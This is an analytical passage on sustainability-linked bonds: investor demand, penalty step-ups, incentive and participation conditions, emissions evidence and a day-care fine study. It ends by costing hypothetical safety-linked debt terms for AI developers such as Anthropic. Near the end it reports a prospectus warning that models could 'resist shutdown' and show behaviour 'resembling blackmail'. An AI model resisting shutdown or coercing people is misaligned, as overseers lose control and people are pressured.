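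Orders for the linked bond were not unusually high. The ordinary ten-year bond attracted more orders in total, and its reopening attracted more for each euro on offer. Orders are also a poor measure of demand. Investors often ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, and the totals include orders from the banks running the sale (€435 million for the linked bond). Orders also depend on the yield. Those for the 30-year bond fell from over €3.2 billion to about €2.1 billion after Slovenia reduced its yield.

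Asset managers bought 54% of Slovenia's sustainability-linked bond but only about 30% of its ordinary ten-year bond, where banks were the largest group of buyers. The label may have attracted funds with sustainability mandates. However, asset managers took almost the same share of the ordinary 30-year bond as of the linked bond, and the seller has some say in who receives the bonds. Showing that the investor base grew would require checking which buyers had not bought Slovenian bonds before.

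The claim of favourable pricing is also doubtful. The linked bond sold at 61 basis points above the mid-swap rate, a common benchmark for euro bonds, compared with 37 for the ordinary ten-year bond about six months later. Market conditions had changed by then and one agency had raised Slovenia's credit rating, so the label may not have caused the higher spread, but these sales provide no evidence that it saved money.

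A company can also attract strong demand for its bonds without getting a lower yield. In 2021 Enel sold three sustainability-linked bonds worth €3.25 billion and received more than €10 billion of orders. But a market report quoted by Berrada and colleagues put the yields 3 to 10 basis points above what Enel's existing debt implied.

### Whether buyers can tell strong targets from weak ones

Issuers that commit to demanding targets would gain access to new investors if those investors preferred such targets. According to Berrada and colleagues' summary, *Picking out "ESG-debt Lemons"* (Aleszczyk and Loumioti, 2024) found that institutional investors don't distinguish between linked bonds with different sustainability impacts, and generally overpay for those with unambitious targets.

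This seems to conflict with Feldhütter and colleagues' finding that prices depend strongly on the size of the penalty. Both can be right, because investors can read the step-up in the bond's terms, but to judge the target they need to know what the company would have done anyway. They may price the step-up carefully and still misjudge the target. In that case, an issuer gains little by choosing a hard target, and an easy one makes it less likely to pay the penalty.

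In a survey of more than 170 European credit investors, reported in Sustainable Investor's *Investors Call Out Issuers on Gaming the Greenium*, high-yield investors worried that companies were borrowing more cheaply without having to meet their targets. They pointed to bonds that the issuer can repay before it has to report its results. Market participants told GlobalCapital that investors had lost interest in linked bonds and that this had discouraged issuers. If so, issuers may have lost any advantage in access to investors that they had during the boom years.

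### What the issuer pays besides interest

Linked bonds might be cheaper to sell. Kim (2025) finds that American companies pay lower underwriting fees (the charge for arranging and selling a bond) on green bonds than on ordinary ones. The difference is 0.25% of the amount raised. The same reduction on a $500 million linked bond would save $1.25 million, enough to cover General Mills' expected penalty if it had a 14% chance of missing its target. Kim reports that linked bonds bring greater financial benefits than green bonds, but the 0.25% figure is for green bonds.

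To get these benefits, the issuer has to pay lawyers to write the target into the contract, collect and publish the data, and hire an outside verifier. Public estimates of these costs for bonds are scarce. The costs are largely fixed, so they matter most to small issuers. On a $100 million bond, the label's yield saving of 1 to 2 basis points is worth only $12,000 to $19,000 a year, which could easily be less than the cost of verification alone.

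The evidence is better for loans. Kim and colleagues estimate an extra cost of up to 18 basis points, or $900,000 a year on a $500 million loan.

Kölbel and Lambillon argue that reputational damage deters issuers from abandoning a public commitment even when the financial penalty is small. Because the damage occurs only after a missed target, it works like a larger step-up and could make the signal credible when a 25-basis-point step-up alone can't. If missing a target reduced the value of an $18.5 billion company by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $18.5 million, over three times General Mills' maximum penalty.

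But the damage from missing a target depends on whether anyone notices and thinks it matters. A company that fears embarrassment also has a reason to choose an easy target, particularly if investors don't reward a hard one.

### Measured and claimed gains

| Gain or cost | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Larger yield discount on a first linked bond | Significant in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample, with no link to the type of target | Measured, but timing may contribute |
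| Higher share price after a bond sale | Average of 0.67% in Berrada and colleagues, with a larger rise for big, overpriced bonds | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
| Higher share price after a linked loan | Little reaction in the EU and a fall of 0.49% in the US in Auzepy and colleagues | No average gain found |
| Lower underwriting fee | 0.25% of the amount raised in Kim | Measured on green bonds |
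| New investors | Statements by the Slovenian Ministry of Finance and S&P Global | Claimed, with no count of new buyers |
| Proof of commitment | Possible in theory if the penalty is large enough | Rarely plausible at 25 bp without reputational damage |
| Extra fees on a linked loan | Up to 18 bp in Kim and colleagues | Measured cost |
| Verification, reporting and legal work on a bond | Required by the bond's terms or market practice | Certain cost of unknown size |
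| Embarrassment after a miss | Argued by Kölbel and Lambillon | Plausible cost of unknown size |

The uncertain items could outweigh the interest. For a company worth $18.5 billion, a lasting rise of 0.03% in the share price would offset a $5.8 million penalty, and no study of share prices could reliably detect a change that small.

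## When a penalty is large enough to change what a company does

When a company sells a sustainability-linked bond, it gets its lower yield, any rise in its share price and any new investors. These gains may explain why it sells the bond, but they give it little reason to cut emissions afterwards, because it keeps them either way. After the sale, only money that still depends on meeting the target can affect whether it cuts emissions, and under the contract that money is the step-up in interest.

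### The incentive condition

Berrada and colleagues derive the condition from the one-period model behind their signalling example. The company sells a bond at price B. At the end of the period it repays the face value, F, and also pays the penalty, G, if it has missed its target. As before, an effort costing f raises its chance of meeting the target from p₀ to p₁, and the interest rate is R. The company and its investors care only about average outcomes.

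The company's position is the price it received, minus the expected repayment in today's money, minus anything it spent on the effort:

Without the effort: B − (F + (1 − p₀)G) ÷ (1 + R)

With the effort: B − (F + (1 − p₁)G) ÷ (1 + R) − f

Both lines contain B and F, so these cancel out of the difference. The company is better off making the effort if

(p₁ − p₀)G ÷ (1 + R) > f

This is the incentive condition, with the expected saving in penalties on the left and the cost of the effort on the right.

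A yield discount raises B, the price investors pay, so it drops out of the condition too. Berrada and colleagues check this for investors who expect no effort, those who expect the effort, and those who pay extra for the environmental improvement. The bond's price differs in each case, but the condition stays the same.

The table shows this for General Mills, whose maximum penalty is $5.8 million in present value. The example assumes that spending $3 million would lower the company's chance of missing the target from 40% to 10%.

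| Value of the yield discount | Result without the effort | Result with the effort | Loss from making the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$2.3 million | −$3.6 million | $1.3 million |
| $4.1 million (9 bp) | $1.8 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| $13.0 million (29 bp) | $10.7 million | $9.4 million | $1.3 million |

With a discount of 29 basis points, the company could easily afford the effort, but it would still be $1.3 million better off skipping it.

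A company that can repay its bond before the test date has less incentive to meet the target, unless the repayment price reflects the penalty. Berrada and colleagues show that this price should include an extra amount larger than the penalty the company would expect to pay if it made no effort to meet the target. They suggest adding the full discounted penalty, because outsiders can't observe how likely the company is to miss the target without that effort.

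### What General Mills' penalty could pay for

General Mills' eleven step-up payments would total about $6.9 million before discounting. An effort that raised its chance of success by an assumed 30 percentage points would save it about $2.1 million on average, which is the most the company should spend on that effort. Discounting the payments lowers this limit to $1.7 million. If the increase is instead 24 points, as estimated earlier for doubling the pace of its cuts, the discounted limit is $1.4 million.

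Doubling the pace would have avoided almost a million tonnes of emissions between 2020 and 2025, because each year's extra cut of 65,000 tonnes adds to the earlier ones. Spread over those tonnes, the $1.4 million penalty is about $1.40 a tonne. That could be enough to justify a project with a very low cost after savings, such as a more efficient boiler that almost pays for itself through lower fuel bills, but not an expensive one.

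The next table shows how large General Mills' step-up would have to be, in basis points, to justify efforts that cost different amounts. It uses the bond's size and dates, with a discount rate of 2.25%.

| Cost of the effort | If success becomes 10 points likelier | 30 points likelier | 60 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 43 | 14 | 7 |
| $2 million | 86 | 29 | 14 |
| $5 million | 215 | 72 | 36 |
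| $10 million | 430 | 143 | 72 |
| $50 million | 2,150 | 716 | 358 |

The customary 25 basis points are enough in only three of these fifteen cases.

A harder target would help only to a limited extent. Extra effort improves a company's chances most when the target is halfway between the emissions expected with and without that effort. For General Mills, on the same estimates, that would have meant a target of about 0.26 million tonnes instead of 0.59. Doubling the pace would then have raised the chance of success by about 38 percentage points, enough to justify spending $2.2 million. The company's emissions vary so much from year to year that no target would have let the same effort raise its chances by much more.

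A company can also increase the penalty by linking more of its debt to sustainability targets. Kocyigit and colleagues put the cost of Enel's missed emissions target at €83 million. This is presumably the total over the remaining lives of the ten linked bonds, since the yearly cost is about €25 million. Enel could justify spending up to about €25 million to lower the risk of an €83 million penalty by 30 percentage points. That could pay for a real project, though it is small compared with Enel's interest bill of more than €5 billion a year.

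### The participation condition

Raising the step-up to several hundred basis points would satisfy the incentive condition, but then the company might not sell the bond. It signs only if its gain from signing covers the penalty it still expects to pay and the cost of the effort:

Gain from signing ≥ (1 − p₁)G ÷ (1 + R) + f

This is the participation condition. Here the yield discount does matter, along with any other benefit of the bond.

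The two conditions pull against each other. To make an effort worthwhile, the discounted penalty has to be at least f ÷ (p₁ − p₀). Putting that into the participation condition gives the smallest gain that will get a company to sign a bond strong enough to change its behaviour:

Smallest gain from signing = f × (1 − p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose General Mills could lower its chance of missing the target from 40% to 10% by spending $10 million. For the penalty to justify that spending, its discounted value would have to be about $33 million, which requires a step-up of 143 basis points. The company would still expect to pay $3.3 million in penalties. To cover both the spending and the expected penalties, it would need to gain $13.3 million by signing, equivalent to a yield about 30 basis points lower for ten years.

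Investors who price the bond fairly would give back the $3.3 million, or about 7 basis points, in return for the chance of collecting the step-up. The other $10 million has to come from another source, and the label's 1 to 2 basis points are worth less than $1 million. If the penalty went to a charity, investors would have no reason to give back the $3.3 million.

Lefournier doubts that investors will pay for the effort. A fund manager who accepts a lower return to reduce a company's emissions is spending clients' money and needs their explicit mandate. Most of the benefit would go to the company's shareholders and other lenders.

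It is also unclear whether issuers gain anything by accepting a larger penalty, because earlier evidence from yields at sale and from later trading prices conflicts. In newer data on bonds sold between 2019 and 2025, those with a step-up had lower credit spreads at sale, but spreads did not differ systematically between large and small step-ups. If that pattern is right, a company that doubles its step-up risks twice the penalty without gaining a lower spread.

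A company that has already decided to do the work can sign comfortably, but the bond then doesn't change what it does. It has committed the $10 million anyway, so its gain from the bond only has to cover the remaining expected penalty. The companies whose behaviour a penalty would change most have the best reason to refuse or weaken it. Ul Haq and Doumbia find some sign of this, since issuers with high carbon dioxide emissions are more likely to use late target dates and early-repayment clauses.

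### Emissions after a bond sale

Berrada and colleagues find that companies that sell linked bonds go on to cut their emissions intensity 6 to 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies, even though this arithmetic suggests that a 25-basis-point step-up should change little. Emissions intensity here means greenhouse gas emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, divided by its revenue. The average company in the sample was cutting its intensity by about 6% a year, so issuers cut theirs roughly twice as fast.

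The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose issuers cut their intensity by 5% a year before selling their bonds and 12% a year afterwards, while other companies went from 5% to 6%. The issuers' rate rose by 7 percentage points and the others' by 1, so the estimated effect of the bond is 6 points. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups, such as a cleaner industry, and of shocks that hit both groups equally. It works only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the bonds.

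The data run from 2018 to 2023 and include about 100 issuers. The estimate stays at about 6 points when the researchers adjust for size, profitability, debt, industry and region, and when they compare each company with its own past. The estimate from that last comparison rises to 7 points if they count only bonds with environmental targets. They found no significant sign that issuers were already pulling ahead before the sale. The difference appears in the year after it.

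Berrada and colleagues found a much weaker result when they repeated the test with total emissions instead of intensity. Issuers' emissions fell only 1 to 3 points a year faster, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of seven versions. The level of emissions did not change significantly when the researchers compared each company with its own past.

Intensity can fall because emissions fall or because revenue rises, and revenue seems to explain most of the gap. After selling a linked bond, issuers' intensity fell by 13% a year on average and their emissions by 3%, which implies revenue growth of roughly 11%. For other companies the figures were 5% and 2%, which implies about 3%. (These are simple averages, and the issuers' figures come mostly from later years.)

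Higher prices could account for some of that revenue. About 36% of the linked bonds in the sample came from utilities and producers of basic materials, whose selling prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. A power company that sells the same electricity at twice the price halves its emissions intensity without changing anything at its plants. The regressions adjust for year and industry separately, so they wouldn't account for a boom in particular industries in particular years. Some of the growth was presumably real, and producing more without emitting more is an improvement. Still, the evidence that issuers' emissions fell faster is thin, with only about 170 yearly observations after a bond sale.

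### The penalty, the company or its reputation

If issuers did improve faster, the penalty may be the reason. Berrada and colleagues lean towards this view and say the incentive condition seems to hold for the average issuer. In one of their additional tests, companies that had sold more than one linked bond improved more than those with a single bond, which is consistent with a penalty effect because more linked debt means a larger total penalty. But the difference is only weakly significant, and it is not statistically significant when they compare each company with its own past. Companies that keep selling linked bonds may also be more committed to improving.

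None of their tests uses the size of the step-up, which would be the most direct way to check whether the penalty explains the improvement. For the penalty alone to explain it, the extra emissions cuts would have to cost only around a dollar or two a tonne for a company like General Mills.

Feldhütter and colleagues, by contrast, judge that the penalties alone are unlikely to have a material effect on companies' transition to a greener economy. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, is that the penalties would add only a small share to the interest bills of General Mills and Enel. The interest bill isn't quite the right comparison, because even a penalty that is tiny next to it could be worth avoiding if the effort costs little. But their conclusion holds for any effort that costs much more than the penalty it avoids.

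Another possibility is that companies already committed to improving are more likely to sell linked bonds. A company that decides in 2021 to close a coal plant may sell a linked bond the same year because it expects to meet the target. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of the bond from that of the decision if both happen at once, even if bond sellers and other companies followed similar trends beforehand. The speed of the improvement fits this explanation. Large projects take years to plan and build, so cuts that appear a year after the sale were probably under way before it.

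Issuers are also more likely than other companies to have sold green bonds before, which suggests commitment. In Berrada and colleagues' data, companies that had already done so account for 28% of issuers' yearly observations, compared with 1% for other companies. The improvement was greater at more profitable companies. Profitability affects which companies can afford to invest, though it isn't part of the incentive condition, because a rich company and a poor one save the same penalty.

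Green bonds carry no penalty, so they offer a rough test of whether the step-up in linked bonds reduces emissions. If emissions also fall after companies sell green bonds, a fall after a linked bond is weak evidence that the step-up caused it. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026), Flammer (2021) and ElBannan and Löffler (2024) found significant falls in emissions, whereas Aswani and Rajgopal (2025) found none. The paper suggests that the effect of a single green project is too small to detect in a whole company's emissions.

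Among syndicated loans made between 2018 and 2022, green loans were associated with large falls in borrowers' emissions, while sustainability-linked loans had a weaker effect on average. This may be because a green loan pays for a specific project, but it shows that emissions can fall after a loan that has no penalty.

The risk to its reputation could also give a company enough reason to meet its target. One market participant told Sustainable Investor that a missed target makes a company's later bonds more expensive. If that added 5 basis points to the cost of $5 billion of new debt, the company would pay $2.5 million more a year, twice General Mills' step-up. Adding the illustrative $18.5 million loss of shareholder value from the last section to G would raise the value of an effort that improved General Mills' chances by 30 percentage points from $1.7 million to up to $7.3 million.

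In data on bonds sold between 2019 and 2025, credit spreads reacted only weakly and unevenly when issuers reported late or disclosed poor results. Shareholders, customers or employees may react more strongly than bond investors, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

Self-selection probably explains most of any improvement. This explanation doesn't depend on cuts being very cheap or on a market reaction that researchers have struggled to find. It also fits the participation condition, under which the companies most willing to sign are those already planning the work. Reputation may add something, especially for well-known companies. The step-up probably matters only for cheap projects and for companies close to their target.

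Many targets fall due in 2025 and 2026, which should allow a better test of whether penalties change what companies do. If missing a target hurts companies, more of them should narrowly meet their targets than narrowly miss them. Either the penalty or concern for reputation could produce that pattern, since both depend on whether the company meets its target. If the pattern were stronger on bonds with larger step-ups, the penalty would be the more likely cause.

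### Whether a small charge can backfire

In the model, a penalty that is too small does not change what a company does. In practice, it might make the company more likely to miss its target than having no penalty would, because the company can treat the penalty as the price of missing it.

The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tracked how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The contract specified a 4 p.m. closing time but no consequence for lateness, and a teacher had to wait when a parent was late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was about 0.7% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels per child. At the start of week 17, these centres dropped the fine without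 explanation.

The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents had to pay for it, and it rose at all six centres. It stayed high after the fine ended.

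Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what the parents learned. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried about a worse response, such as losing the child's place. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a replication project using online surveys, describes another explanation: the fine turned a favour into a service with a price, so parents stopped feeling guilty.

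A step-up could affect a company in the same way. A company that breaks an ordinary climate pledge doesn't know how investors, campaigners or its own staff will respond. A step-up sets at least part of the cost in advance, at a low amount. Managers who wanted to meet the target on principle may then find it harder to justify spending $10 million on a project to avoid a $5.8 million penalty.

The size of this effect would depend on how far paying the penalty seems to make up for missing the target. If General Mills would otherwise lose $18.5 million of shareholder value by missing its target, the step-up adds $5.8 million to the cost. But if paying it made the miss look excusable and cut the $18.5 million loss by more than about a third, the company would have less reason to try to meet the target than with no penalty.

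Companies probably wouldn't respond to a penalty as strongly as parents did to the day-care fine. The owner of a day-care centre set the fine and also controlled any harsher response, so parents could infer from the fine something about what she would do. Bondholders collect the step-up on a linked bond, but they don't speak for customers, regulators or the press, who can still react to a missed target. A linked bond also makes a miss more visible, because the issuer has to publish the result and an outsider has to check it. Companies also routinely compare costs and benefits, so they have less guilt for a price to displace.

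A penalty's effect also depends on its size. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine might have stopped lateness altogether, and they don't claim that every fine backfires. Their study covers one small fine in one city.

Berrada and colleagues compared each bond issuer with its own past and found that total emissions did not rise significantly after the sale, so there is no clear sign that the bonds backfired. The average could still hide some companies that made less effort once they knew what missing a target would cost. The borrowers with undisclosed loan terms whose ESG scores fell after signing may be an example.

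## What penalties of this size would cost a frontier AI developer

The incentive condition, that an effort must cost less than the penalty it is expected to avoid, applies to safety targets as it does to emissions targets. Testing it for a frontier AI developer requires knowing how much the developer borrows and what the effort costs. Borrowing figures became easier to find in October 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the registration statement for its stock-market listing.

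### What Anthropic and OpenAI borrow

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), as summarised in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), discloses that the company owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes at 30 June 2026. These are loans that can convert into shares instead of being repaid in cash. In September a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley enlarged Anthropic's revolving credit facility from about $3 billion to $15 billion. The facility runs for five years, with an interest margin of 0.75 percentage points if Anthropic has an A credit rating and 1.25 points at BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

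The Amazon notes may no longer matter as debt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi advises readers to treat Anthropic's convertible notes as already converted. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the company's debt at zero at the end of June, possibly for a similar reason.

Much larger sums finance the chips that Anthropic uses. In each of two deals, a separate company borrows money, buys chips from the manufacturer Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion, and the second, announced on 26 October, is worth $63 billion. Anthropic can also pay Broadcom's rent with notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion in total, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

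OpenAI has a smaller credit line. It started at $4 billion in October 2024, according to Finance News Network's *Anthropic secures US$2.5bn credit facility as Wall Street deepens AI investment spree* (2025). The business newspaper Mint reports that Bank of America added $520 million in the summer of 2026, which took the line above $5 billion. OpenAI had not drawn on it.

The table shows what a missed target would add to the yearly interest on each debt if the borrower had drawn the full amount.

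| Debt | Amount | Who owes it | Extra interest at 5 bp | At 25 bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revolving credit facility | $15 billion | Anthropic | $7.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Convertible notes to Amazon | $6.2 billion | Anthropic | $3.1 million | $15.5 million |
| Notes for Broadcom's rent | up to $42 billion | Anthropic | $21 million | $105 million |
| First chip deal | $35 billion | Separate company | $17.5 million | $87.5 million |
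| Second chip deal | $63 billion | Separate company | $31.5 million | $157.5 million |
| OpenAI's credit line | over $5 billion | OpenAI | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

None of these reports mentions a safety-linked term in any of the debt, and the conditions they describe are financial. The margin on Anthropic's credit facility varies with its credit rating, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets. A safety term could still exist, because press reports only summarise the credit agreement and Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. But lenders to AI developers evidently know how to make money conditional on performance, so adding a safety term would take little new legal work.

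### About an hour of revenue, or five

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour. With the $15 billion facility fully drawn, a 5-basis-point penalty would cost the company $7.5 million a year, or 59 minutes of revenue. A 25-basis-point penalty would cost $37.5 million a year, or just under five hours of revenue.

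Before the filing, journalists used Anthropic's run rate, a projection of recent revenue over a full year, which had reached $65 billion by the end of July. This gives almost the same result: the smaller penalty equals about one hour of revenue and the larger about five. Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) cites a company projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. If revenue grew that much, a 25-basis-point penalty would equal less than two hours of it.

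These comparisons show only that Anthropic could easily afford the penalty. They also overstate the likely penalty, because they assume that Anthropic draws the whole facility, which it has little need to do. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more. The share sale in November brought in about $79.4 billion.

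If Anthropic drew nothing, the penalty could raise its costs only through the commitment fee. If that fee were 35% of the adjusted margin, as assumed earlier for a €1 billion facility, adding 5 basis points to the margin would cost about $2.6 million a year, and adding 25 basis points would cost about $13.1 million. If the fee were fixed, the penalty would be zero. The same applies to OpenAI's undrawn line.

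Anthropic's credit rating affects the facility's cost more than a typical sustainability ratchet would. A fall from A to BBB- would add 50 basis points, or $75 million a year on the full $15 billion. That is twice the cost of a 25-basis-point safety penalty and ten times the cost of a 5-basis-point one.

### Chip debt would pass the penalty on through rent

An upper estimate applies the penalty to the credit facility and both chip deals, which total $113 billion. At 25 basis points, the extra interest would be about $280 million a year, or a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue. The estimate leaves out the Broadcom notes because they cover rent on the chips, so including them could count the same financing twice.

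Anthropic doesn't owe most of that $113 billion. The lenders in a chip deal can raise the interest only for the separate company that borrowed from them. Anthropic owes that company rent, so it would bear the penalty only if the lease raised the rent whenever a missed safety target raised the interest. If the lease fixed the rent, the separate company would pay the penalty, even though only Anthropic could meet the target.

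Even if the lease passed on the full penalty, the rent would rise only slightly. Anthropic expects to pay about $125.2 billion in rent for Broadcom equipment over five years, excluding interest, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026). That averages $25 billion a year. A penalty of 25 basis points on both chip deals would be $245 million a year, about 1% of the average annual rent, assuming the rent covers the equipment in both deals. The penalty would take time to reach that amount, because deliveries under the second deal start only in 2027.

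Many of the chip lenders have little reason to ask for a safety term. Broadcom backs most of the first deal, so those lenders depend mainly on Broadcom's credit. Only about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid after the senior debt, exposes investors to Anthropic directly. A 25-basis-point penalty on that debt would be $11 million a year. For the second deal, bankers had earlier proposed $18 billion of junior debt in a $60 billion package, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). The same penalty on that amount would be $45 million a year.

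A safety penalty on the notes for Broadcom's rent would affect Anthropic more directly, since Anthropic itself owes them. However, their interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so the penalty would take no money out of the company at first. If the notes later turned into shares, existing shareholders might pay the penalty by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. The notes already carry a much larger increase than 25 basis points, from 9% interest in normal conditions to 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

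### What a penalty could pay for

The incentive condition turns these yearly sums into a limit on how much a developer should spend to comply. The calculation assumes that Anthropic draws the full $15 billion for five years, that missing a target raises the interest in all five years, and that an effort to comply raises the chance of compliance by 50 percentage points. It doesn't discount later payments.

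A 5-basis-point penalty would total $37.5 million over the five years. Cutting the chance of paying it from 100% to 50%, for example, would save $18.75 million on average, so Anthropic should spend no more than about $19 million to do so. At 25 basis points, the limit is about $94 million. For the same reduction to justify giving up $1 billion, the penalty would have to total $2 billion, or $400 million a year, which would require a step-up of about 267 basis points.

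Whether those limits are high or low depends on how much the commitment costs to keep. A published safety report might cost $1 million in staff time, and an outside audit of one model might cost $10 million. Both figures are illustrative, and the true costs could be several times higher without changing the comparison much.

Delaying a model is far more expensive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, which means monthly revenue grew by about $0.6 billion each month. If a one-month delay put revenue a month behind, Anthropic would earn about $0.6 billion less each month until it caught up. The loss would total about $0.6 billion if it caught up after one month, or $7.2 billion if it took a year.

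This calculation assumes that all of the growth depends on the new model, which overstates the cost if customers would keep signing up for existing models. It could understate the cost if customers moved permanently to a competitor. Lower sales would also reduce computing costs, but probably only slightly, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its cloud computing whether or not it uses it.

| Commitment | Assumed cost | Step-up needed on $15 billion | Step-up needed on $113 billion |
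|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | $1 million | 0.3 bp | 0.04 bp |
| Outside audit, no delay | $10 million | 2.7 bp | 0.4 bp |
| Outside audit, release a week late | $150 million | 40 bp | 5.3 bp |
| Delay of a month, caught up after one month | $600 million | 160 bp | 21 bp |
| Any sacrifice of $1 billion | $1 billion | 267 bp | 35 bp |
| Delay of a month, caught up after a year | $7.2 billion | 1,920 bp | 255 bp |

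The last column assumes that the leases would pass the whole penalty on to Anthropic.

A penalty of 5 basis points on the credit facility is large enough for the report and for the audit, provided the audit doesn't delay a release. If the audit delays the model by a week, which would cost about $140 million on the same reasoning, even 25 basis points is too small. The auditor's fee is therefore a poor guide to what an audit costs a developer. Commitments that can stop or slow a release are the most likely to affect safety and also the most expensive.

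The penalty would be a stronger incentive in the upper case than on the credit facility alone. If Anthropic bore a 25-basis-point penalty on all $113 billion, avoiding it could justify spending about $706 million, enough to cover the cheaper of the two one-month delays. But this would require a safety term in every contract, leases that passed the penalty on to Anthropic, and lenders to the chip companies who cared enough to ask for such a term.

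The limit on worthwhile spending also depends on the other assumptions. Anthropic fully controls whether it publishes a report, so publishing could raise the chance of compliance from zero to 100%, which would double the limit. A two-way ratchet of 5 basis points also doubles it, because the gap between meeting and missing the target is then 10 basis points. If the first test came after two years, only three years of higher interest would remain, and the limit at 25 basis points would fall from $94 million to $56 million. If the company were already 95% likely to comply, further effort could add at most 5 percentage points and would be worth only $9.4 million.

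### What a safety label could be worth

A developer would also need to gain enough from signing. Suppose an effort raises the developer's chance of complying from 40% to 90%, and the penalty is just large enough to make that effort worthwhile. To meet the participation condition, the developer must then gain at least 1.2 times the cost of the effort from signing. That is $12 million for the $10 million audit and $720 million for the cheaper one-month delay.

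The best estimate for bonds is that investors pay 1 to 2 basis points for a sustainability label. If a safety label were worth as much on a fully drawn $15 billion facility, Anthropic would save $1.5 million to $3 million a year, or $7.5 million to $15 million over five years. That might cover the audit, but it is only around 1 or 2% of what the delay would require.

Even this small saving is doubtful on a bank loan. In August 2026 banks were competing to join Anthropic's credit facility because they hoped to win roles in its share sale. Anthropic asked the most active ones for about $1.25 billion each. A bank that lends to earn fees elsewhere has probably already accepted a low margin, so a sustainability-linked label could reduce it only slightly. That motive may have weakened since the listing, but a company planning to borrow and spend on this scale will have other fee-earning work to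 offer banks.

Lenders may be competing to serve Anthropic as a bank client, but investors still demand high yields on its riskier debt. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, fund managers expect the major agencies to rate Anthropic in the double-B range, one or two notches below investment grade. The smaller agency KBRA had already rated it BB+ in June. Junior debt from its financing deals has traded at yields above 10%.

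An investment-grade rating would be worth far more than a sustainability-linked label. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the US market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the market for lower-rated ones at $1.7 trillion. Many pension funds and insurers can buy only investment-grade bonds. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings for the two companies by September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company hopes to reach investment grade and to use debt in future, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*.

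A safety label would do little to ease doubts about Anthropic's credit rating, because an outside audit of a model doesn't address the reasons for them. A portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, quoted in The Business Times, expects the rating to depend on how the agencies view Anthropic's spending commitments, its short history and its circular relationships with suppliers that also fund it. The commitments total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

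Safety could still matter more to lenders than emissions usually do, because an accident could damage the borrower's ability to repay. A model that caused serious harm might bring lawsuits or force the company to withdraw its main product. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" and show behaviour "resembling blackmail". If lenders believed that regular audits cut the yearly chance of default by 0.1 percentage points, and expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, the audits would be worth 6 basis points to them, or $9 million a year on $15 billion. A lender could give up part of that sum and still benefit financially, which is rarely possible with a carbon target.

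This reasoning is limited because lenders have a financial interest in preventing accidents that would bankrupt the company, but not in preventing the larger harm to everyone else. As an extreme example, Thezvi says that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A price set by lenders would therefore leave out the risks that worry many AI safety researchers most.

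### Why a small term might still help

The case for a safety term with a small penalty is strongest where a duty costs little, is easy to check and is easy to neglect. Examples include publishing test results on time and giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release, if the evaluator works while the company runs its own tests. A developer in a hurry might skip these duties because nobody at the company loses anything when they are neglected. A $7.5 million charge would give the finance department a reason to ask whether the report was ready.

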